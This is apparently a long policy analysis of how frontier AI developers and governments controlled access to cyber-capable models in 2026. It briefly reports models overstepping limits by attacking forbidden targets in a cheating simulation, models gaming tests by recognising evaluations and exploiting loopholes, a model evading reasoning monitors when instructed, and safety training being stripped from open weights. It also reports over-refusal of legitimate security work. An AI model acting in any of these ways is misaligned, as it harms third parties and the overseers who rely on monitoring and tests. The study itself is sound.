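- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when somebody gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser test, opening a single web page file let Astra run commands on the computer. In the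 operating system test, it went from an account with no special rights to complete control of the machine. These results bear mainly on the first condition. They show what Astra can do with suitable tools and without its usual restrictions, which is more than an ordinary customer can get from it.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful security requests more reliably, including during jailbreak attempts, and extended its monitoring across conversations. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so what the company knows about users can restrict their access as well as expand it.

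OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the rating was announced. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Daybreak customers got access first and that the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would follow. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses the more advanced security tasks, including writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for such work, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow.

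An ordinary subscriber at the hospital therefore got a model that was much better at programming but would not confirm which of the suspected flaws an intruder could use. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. They might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. A person using ChatGPT could review a paused action and let it continue, but if a program called the model directly, the task would stop.

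Anthropic had instead chosen a limited release for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's decision let the public use Astra without that wait, for anything the safeguards did not catch. But it also gave anyone with a subscription and a good enough jailbreak access to a model that OpenAI itself considers capable of attacking well-protected systems. Whether the decision was wise depends largely on how well the safeguards work.

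### Daybreak by the end of 2026

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI rates this model Critical too and plans to extend it to everyone in Red, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reported that users must meet additional identity and security requirements. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when asked for high-risk work.

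In the spring the levels differed mainly in what they permitted, but they now also differ in capability. In May, OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than the ordinary model and did not expect it to be much more capable. GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so defenders outside Red now have a less capable model for most of that work.

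OpenAI has meanwhile brought in more users, partly through other organisations. Both levels have been available through Amazon's cloud service since August, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that approved partners can build either level into their own security products. NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts their use at up to 300 billion tokens a month.

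### Who passes the identity check

The case for verified access depends on admitting defenders whom nobody would have thought to invite, but identity checks can exclude some of them. The Forum acknowledges that such checks add friction, raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users who want to remain anonymous. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms, for instance because they investigate criminal gangs or live under governments that dislike their findings. Others may lack a document that the system accepts. The checks may also fail to stop criminals who use stolen identities.

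Verification mistakes are hard to correct. In August 2026 OpenAI stated on a help page that people who failed verification could not try again or appeal, and that support staff could not overturn or explain the result. On the same page, OpenAI apologised for a technical error in verification, after which it had removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts. Users it invited to verify again had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. Large customers might instead apply through OpenAI's staff, so an independent researcher was more likely to face the automated check alone.

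This fits poorly with OpenAI's wish not to decide centrally who may defend themselves. The company still chooses the criteria and runs the check, and in these cases its decision was final. Objective rules protect applicants from favouritism but not from being misclassified. Letting applicants appeal to a human reviewer would remove much of this objection without opening the programme to unverified users.

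Cost is another barrier. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford the necessary contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on face attackers' automated tools without the same help. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lends this some support. It lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and NVIDIA among the first participants, all of which already have security staff.

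Some of OpenAI's programmes address this. Both individuals and companies can apply to Daybreak. By April, Codex for Open Source had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 projects, and OpenAI has given grants to small firms that specialise in finding flaws. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. A county hospital could plausibly benefit. The money is less helpful to a researcher who can afford the service but has no acceptable document, and maintainers still depend on OpenAI to select their projects.

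Wider permissions for verified users are most fairly compared with other ways of restricting a dangerous capability. An unknown researcher is more likely to pass an identity check than to be invited to a programme for selected partners. Open weights would give that researcher access without any check, but would give criminals the same access.

### When a verified user does harm

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it now or what that person intends. Criminals who want GPT-6 Cyber could steal a defender's login instead of posing as a defender. In response, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to log in from June 2026 with a method that resists phishing, the use of fake websites to trick people into handing over their passwords. From September, every individual account in Daybreak needed a physical security key. Organisations could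 instead confirm in May that their own login system resisted phishing.

A security key makes it much harder to take over an account remotely. It does little to stop an approved employee from selling access, or a contractor who tests a client's network from also robbing other companies. Against these people, the provider has to rely on monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. Identity checks also help, because people who have given their real names know that the police can find them. That should deter a professional with a career to lose more than it deters a gang working from a country where it has little fear of arrest.

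When people use its models through other organisations, OpenAI has to rely on those organisations' checks as well as its own. It warned in April that it may see less of who these users are and what they are doing. Four months later it offered both Daybreak levels through Amazon. When a partner builds Daybreak Red into a security product, OpenAI has vetted the partner but may know much less about the partner's customers. Hospitals without their own specialists usually get security tools this way, so closing the route would hurt the defenders the programme is meant to reach.

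A model can also cause harm when its user is honest. An engineer may ask an AI agent to test one server and find that it has broken into another company's. After a break-in of this kind at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a simulation with impossible or very difficult tasks and tempting ways to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the trials, and Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement, but the test was modelled on one known incident. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to, so the company can't rely on monitoring to catch every failure.

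### Monitoring and private work

Providers need records to monitor use, but defenders often have good reasons not to leave any. A security team that asks a model about a flaw in a hospital's software may be describing an unfixed flaw that would let attackers in. If the provider stores thousands of such conversations, they become a target for thieves. Some business customers therefore use models under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which the provider does not keep their requests.

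In April OpenAI warned that users of its more permissive models might face limits on this arrangement, because it cannot see what they are doing. Anthropic has the same difficulty, as its exemptions from data retention show. The Forum accepts that controlling access without detailed monitoring may be better for customers who handle sensitive or classified information. These might include a national cyber agency that the provider already knows well. However, a provider that gives up monitoring for them depends more heavily on having vetted them correctly and on nobody having taken over their accounts.

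Users also worry about what else a provider will do with their work. In late October 2026 OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if members had chosen not to share it. CyberScoop reported that researchers objected that they might be training a competitor to their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

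That answer separates two purposes that the original notice combined. Independent researchers may accept that OpenAI keeps their requests for a limited time to look for abuse. They have far less reason to accept it if the same records help OpenAI build a product that replaces them. A rule that kept safety records apart from training data, and that outsiders could check, would deprive OpenAI of some useful data but would give defenders less reason to take their work to a model that nobody monitors.

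## The case for testing and limited release before general access

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, instead of relying on safeguards as OpenAI later did with GPT-6 Astra. Supporters of Anthropic's approach want developers to test new models before release. If a model could cause severe harm, they want the people who must prepare for that harm to get it first, and everyone else to get access as the safeguards improve.

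The delay is meant to give defenders a head start, because repairing software usually takes longer than attacking it. Suppose a company that maintains patient records software for hundreds of hospitals gets a new model on the same morning as a criminal gang. The gang needs only one usable flaw and can attack that afternoon. The company has to find the flaws, write repairs, check that these don't break anything else and wait for the hospitals to install them. With a head start of a few months, it could do most of this before the gang begins. Open release gives the company no head start, and general access gives it one only for abilities that the safeguards keep from the gang.

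### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reproduced some of the test results behind the decision to withhold it. Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox, but the model could presumably turn unfixed flaws into working attacks too.

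Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations to search their own systems for weaknesses, and it donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It planned to test and improve new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, and later release other models as capable as Mythos. If a safeguard fails on the weaker model, less damage results, and the developer still learns how people got past it.

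Willison, a software developer without access to the model, thought the caution was justified, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. He based his view partly on evidence from outside Anthropic. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had recently said that the AI-written security reports they received used to be mostly rubbish but that many were now very good.

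On 2 June, after the partners had reported thousands of serious flaws, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Many worked in industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members were vendors that maintain software for others, including governments. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access, because an intruder in a partner's network might otherwise be able to use the model too.

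By this standard, the company that maintains the records program might get a place, but a single county hospital would not. That is a sensible way to allocate scarce places, because one repair by the company protects every hospital that installs it. But such a repair doesn't help with weaknesses particular to one hospital, such as a badly configured server or a program its own staff wrote.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public on 9 June, a week after writing that no developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. The statement and the release are consistent if Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, as Anthropic's warning about refusals of legitimate security work suggests. The public would then have had access to the model's general abilities without most of its hacking abilities, as OpenAI's customers later did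 with Astra. Outsiders still had little chance to judge what had changed in that week. A US government directive later temporarily suspended access to Fable 5.

### Who gets the head start

Anthropic chose the partners itself, and large technology companies were prominent among the first. In a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, four employees of the American telecommunications company Comcast argue that individual developers should not make such decisions alone. No developer knows all the software that critical infrastructure depends on, so it may overlook whole industries. The June expansion supports this, since Anthropic used it to fill gaps in its first selection.

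Comcast's employees also worry about competition. A bank that can search its systems with Mythos can offer its customers better security than a bank that can't. The bank without access may never learn whether Anthropic considered it unimportant or didn't know anyone there. Comcast might benefit from rules that favour operators of critical infrastructure, but its employees' objection applies equally to small companies, which have fewer contacts at AI developers and less to offer them as customers.

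Defenders in poorer countries are likely to wait even longer. Most countries still had no partner after the June expansion. Most also have fewer than 100 million inhabitants, so an attack on the national power company could black out an entire country and still affect fewer people than Anthropic estimated for its typical partner. Anthropic's figure described most partners and was not a minimum, but any selection based on the number of people affected will tend to give small countries low priority.

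Anthropic replies that the restriction is temporary and that it is widening access as quickly as it safely can. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools eventually. It planned to add more members overseas, with priority for essential infrastructure, critical open-source software and safety testers. Meanwhile, it offered Claude Security, a product that scans code with publicly available models, and gave trusted security teams, on request, the search tools it had built for its partners. Defenders everywhere also benefit when a partner repairs software they use. These measures reduce the disadvantage but do not remove it, because a small organisation using Claude Security has a less capable model than the partners have.

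The Comcast authors would base access on public rules, and take as their model the way security researchers report flaws. In the early years, some researchers published flaws at once, companies sometimes denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered. Under what came to be called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, researchers now normally tell the company privately and give it time to prepare a repair. Similar rules for early access to AI models would have to settle five matters:

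- who is eligible and how to apply
- what participants must do in return, such as protecting the model and sharing what they learn
- in what order organisations get access
- who coordinates the process
- who sets the rules for using the model and the penalties for breaking them

They would judge eligibility mainly by what would happen to national security, the economy or public safety if an organisation stopped working. They think existing American bodies could coordinate this without a new licensing system, and that governments may have to share the cost.

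Published rules would let a rejected water company challenge a mistake, though they would not create more places. They would also make it harder for a developer to favour its best customers while citing security as the reason. Anthropic adopted part of this idea in October, when it moved Glasswing's members into its verification programme. Organisations can now see what each tier permits and apply, but Anthropic still writes the rules and judges the applications.

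### How capability thresholds work

Developers also have to decide which models are dangerous enough to hold back. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have published frameworks for this, and the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares how those frameworks treat cyberattacks.

A developer first names a risk and works out how it could happen. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, it might list the steps from choosing the target to locking the records, then ask which step stops most would-be attackers. If that step is writing a working exploit, a model that can reliably write one would remove the main obstacle. The developer sets the threshold at that ability and tests whether the model has reached it. If it has, the developer adds safeguards or restricts the model's development or release.

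Thresholds can also be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the probability of serious harm, which is more relevant but which nobody can estimate reliably. Most members use capabilities as a compromise, while Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. The table summarises the members' thresholds for cyberattacks as of January 2026.

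| Company | What the model can do at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected company network by itself, exploits critical new flaws before defenders can repair them, or enables fraud that causes widespread economic damage |
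| Microsoft | High: gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: helps low-skilled people exploit major flaws, or experts attack hardened targets in new ways |
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits new flaws in many hardened systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack, with little human direction |

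Most of these thresholds address one of two dangers: that a model will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it will carry them out by itself. But the companies differ on who the attacker is. Amazon assumes someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while Microsoft's levels begin with less skilled people. Words such as "material", "meaningful" and "significant" also leave a lot to judgement, as the Forum acknowledges, so two members could get identical scores for the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. The frameworks generally contain little about expert hackers working for governments, who may need less help but could do the most damage.

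Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find out the most it can do, then again with the safeguards in place, and once more close to release. They may give it puzzles that require breaking into a small system, or test it in a simulated company network. Security experts may also try to get dangerous help from it. Controlled trials measure uplift more directly by comparing people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. The Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but accepts that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

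Thresholds help companies agree on when to be careful, but they don't settle what a developer should do after a model crosses one, as the different decisions about Mythos Preview and Astra show. Supporters of general access and limited release disagree on that question.

### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

Companies can ignore or rewrite voluntary thresholds, and those that never adopted any can release what they like. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. He was replying to the open-weights letter and to people who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban.

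Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. To reduce it, he proposed restricting sales of advanced chips to China and acting against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

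Testing addresses Amodei's second fear, that people will misuse powerful models or that the models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase this danger, but wants tests to establish whether they do. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He agreed with most of the letter's economic arguments but did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

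A rule that treats open and closed models alike could still affect them very differently. If a hosted model fails a test, its developer can add filters, check users' identities or limit access to certain customers, and then try again. Once a model's weights are published, its developer can't enforce any of these measures. A demanding test might therefore keep the most capable open-weight models off the market without banning them. Anthropic would benefit from that because it competes with them. Neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories said what result should prevent a release.

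He also accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. If China does not cooperate, an American law could delay American models while leaving the strongest Chinese ones untested.

### Testing by the US government

The American government was already testing unreleased models by agreement with their developers. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

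President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

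The process closely resembles Glasswing, except that the government gets access first. It may also reach some defenders Anthropic does not select, because the order told agencies to make suitable tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Developers cannot train their models on the answers to classified tests, as they could with published ones, but outsiders also cannot check whether the tests are fair or measure the right things.

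Unlike Amodei's proposal, the order makes participation voluntary, and it rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The commentary on Mondaq suggested that participation might become close to compulsory anyway, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that industry executives also thought it risky to avoid the review, and that OpenAI had delayed new models while officials finalised the details.

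Those details, which officials discussed with companies on 4 August, also differ from Amodei's proposal in scope. According to Ramkumar's sources, the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, probably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and exempts American open-weight models. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once their weights are public. The exemption may have mattered little at first, because most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and a voluntary American review was unlikely to reach them. But a company could avoid the review by releasing its model's weights, which would make the model harder to control.

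The White House did not publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued in September that this favoured the large companies that had seen it, and noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A developer can hardly prepare for a review without having read its criteria. If the exemption ends, this will disadvantage small open-source developers most.

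Companies and politicians have since moved towards stricter rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements based on models' capabilities, including evaluation before deployment. At the end of that month, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees to review the auditors' findings. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

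By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

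### Schemes that tie openness to test results

Governments or developers that test open-weight models also need to decide how to act on each result. Several published schemes offer more choices than releasing the weights or keeping them private. The framework by Tse and colleagues, of Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers, named after learning, exploration and frontier work, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, recommend a more loosely defined series of steps in *Beyond the Binary*.

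| Scheme | Low risk | Intermediate risk | High risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Full release of weights, with documentation and continued attention to reported problems | Staged release, hosted access, or access for vetted researchers and auditors | No release until the developer has reassessed the model | Mainly the developer |
| Toh and Jain | Open weights and anonymous use | Open or restricted weights, with more checks on users as capability rises | No public download; vetted organisations get monitored access | An independent evaluation body |
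| Özcan and colleagues | Open weights | Downloads for verified researchers; others experiment without direct access to the weights | Some models may stay unavailable to most of the world | Developers, following standards from public AI safety institutes |

Tse and colleagues assign a model to a zone according to the risk that remains after its safeguards, including the risk from versions that others might modify. They would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because its developer cannot exclude anyone or intervene after release. The zone also depends on how well society can defend itself. A model that could attack many hospitals today might move from red to yellow once those hospitals had repaired their systems.

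Toh and Jain score a model on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its intended purpose and safety record. The highest of the four scores determines the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by describing it as a tutoring tool. Autonomy has its own score because a model that can act for long periods without supervision may do more damage than an equally capable one that only answers questions.

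The schemes disagree most about the strongest models. Toh and Jain would never publish the weights of a model at or near the frontier. Tse and colleagues would allow it if the remaining risk were acceptable, and Z.AI has tried a staged release of this kind. Citing dual-use risks, it first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a company committed to open weights can still give defenders a head start. It is weaker evidence that the scheme would stop a dangerous release, since Z.AI helped write the framework and had a commercial interest in publishing the model.

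An independent evaluator would reduce that conflict of interest, but it would need standards that developers in different countries accept. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in July 2025. By then, Anthropic had warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on a set of general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody could tell without a shared test.

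### What tests can miss

Limited release and tiered schemes depend on tests to reveal danger before the public gets a model, but tests sometimes exaggerate the danger. The Forum notes that a model may solve a hacking puzzle because the solution was in its training data, and that simulated networks often have no defenders to notice an intruder. A developer that relied on such results might withhold a model that would cause little trouble in the real world.

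Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. How well a model performs depends on the instructions, tools and computing time that testers give it, and developers have no standard way of choosing these. Criminals with more patience may later get better results than the testers did. Once models score close to 100% on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. In biology, researchers cannot let volunteers try to make a pandemic virus, so they have to rely on safer tasks, and the results may not predict whether a model would help someone make one.

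Open weights cause a further problem because people may use a different model from the one testers examined. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Testers who had checked the original model's refusals would have learned almost nothing about the altered version.

Supporters of testing reply that developers can first retrain their own model to comply with harmful requests and measure what it can then do, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case testing necessary before any release of frontier weights. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights, and developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the tools or the form of release. Worst-case testing is a much better guide to an open-weight model's risks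 than testing its refusals, but it can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, and a well-funded attacker may spend more on retraining than the developer did.

Limited release also reveals some abilities that the tests miss. Partners who use a model on real systems for several months will notice them while the developer can still change or withdraw the model. This works only if partners report what they find and the developer is willing to postpone a wider launch.

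An alarming result from a well-designed test is usually stronger evidence than a reassuring one. When Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks where its predecessor had produced two, Anthropic had good reason to delay release, even if the test had flaws. If the model had produced none, the reason might have been only that the testers gave it the wrong tools. A company therefore needs much more evidence before publishing weights than before opening a hosted model to the public.

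## Does broad access help defenders more than attackers?

The signatories of the open-weights letter say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. In the reply Anthropic published, Dario Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. Both claims could be true. A hospital's engineer may need a strong model because criminals have one, yet the hospital may still be less safe than when neither side had one. An example of a model helping a defender therefore supports the signatories but doesn't answer Amodei. Answering him requires comparing how much each side gains and how quickly.

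The tests that Amodei proposes can show what a model could do to a network, but not how soon thousands of hospitals will install an update, which also affects the balance between attack and defence.

### How much a head start is worth

Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a hospital's records program. After getting the model, defenders need *p* days to deliver a repair to users, and attackers need *a* days to exploit the flaw. If defenders get the model *d* days before attackers, users are exposed for *p* − *d* − *a* days, or zero if that is negative.

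With p = 90 and a = 5, hospitals are exposed for 85 days if attackers and defenders get the model at the same time. If defenders start 60 days early, this falls to 25 days. Cutting the repair time from 90 days to 30 without a head start would have the same effect, so money spent on faster repairs can partly replace restrictions on a model.

By the same calculation, broad access leaves defenders better off only if it shortens repairs by more than it shortens attacks. Suppose that before the model existed, attackers needed 60 days and repairs took 90 (p), which left hospitals exposed for 30. If everybody gets the model at once and attackers then need only 5 days, defenders have to cut p to 35 days to be as safe as before.

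The example covers a single flaw and assumes that every hospital installs the repair. In practice some never do, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. But defenders with a good model also remove flaws that attackers would have found years later, so a head start can have lasting benefits that the calculation leaves out.

In biology, the same head start may achieve very little. Suppose a vaccine takes 1,000 days to develop and distribute, and attackers need 100 days to make a virus. If defenders start 60 days early, the exposed period falls from 900 days to 840, a reduction of 7%, compared with 71% in the software example. Even that small gain assumes that defenders know which virus to prepare for. A software company can repair the flaw that a model finds, but nobody can vaccinate the public against every virus that somebody might make.

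Amodei fears that capable models may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He thinks developing defences would take several years at best, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the introduction of Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right about how long attack and defence take, a few months of limited release could help computer security considerably but would do almost nothing for biosecurity. Developers would have to keep the dangerous ability from attackers for years, or wait until society had defences that work against many diseases. However, he may underestimate how long attackers need, since making a virus takes laboratory skill as well as information.

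### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Project Glasswing has produced the most detailed figures on how defenders use a powerful model. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the project began, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

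Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It published the number of serious flaws that had reached each stage between discovery and repair.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reports a flaw and rates it serious | 6,202 |
| Security specialists check the report | 1,752 |
| They confirm that the flaw is real | 1,587 |
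| They confirm that it is also serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic tells the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers repair it | 75 |

About nine in ten of the model's reports that specialists checked described real flaws. But maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws they had been told about. Across all levels of severity, they had repaired 97 of 1,596, or about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

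These counts probably understate how much the maintainers fixed. Many had received their reports only recently, and they normally have 90 days before the details become public. Anthropic also thought it was missing some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. Still, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Giving the model to thousands more people would have produced more reports without adding anyone to handle them.

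Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. If everyone updated within that time, p would be about 59 days, and a 60-day head start would be enough. But the two-week average presumably covers only flaws that have been patched, and some users, such as a hospital whose records program is three versions out of date, may take far longer than 45 days to update.

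Companies can patch flaws faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the customers were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This is good evidence for broad access, because the customers needed neither an invitation to Glasswing nor its model. However, this figure is not directly comparable with the open-source one, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were.

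OpenAI's count of the open-source projects it has scanned for free measures how many maintainers got help, not how many flaws they then fixed.

Repairs have since increased across the industry. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 flaws in October. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. So far, the new models seem to have sped up defenders' discovery of flaws more than attackers' exploitation of them. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the record number of patches means more work for the hospital's IT department.

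Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects attackers to benefit more, at least for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasons. An attack either works or fails, and an AI system can use that signal to improve by trial and error. Defenders rarely get such a signal, because a quiet week may mean that their defences held or that nobody attacked. They also work on live systems. An attacker whose AI agent fails can try again, but a defender's agent that blocks the wrong connection may cut a hospital off from its own records. A person therefore has to approve each step, which slows the defence down.

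His argument applies better to the hospital than to the company that writes its software. The company can run a known attack against a repaired copy of the program and see whether the attack still works, which gives its AI tools a signal nearly as clear as the attacker's. Broad access may therefore help software companies soon and the organisations that run their software much later.

### The December 2026 test of a protected network

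Finding flaws in source code is only one step in an attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the results.

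Earlier simulations contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. The Zero Energy simulation had none, and it followed many recommended security practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Each model had to find a route through the network without human help.

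| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools as needed. The institute had not seen models do this in its earlier simulations. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold out much longer.

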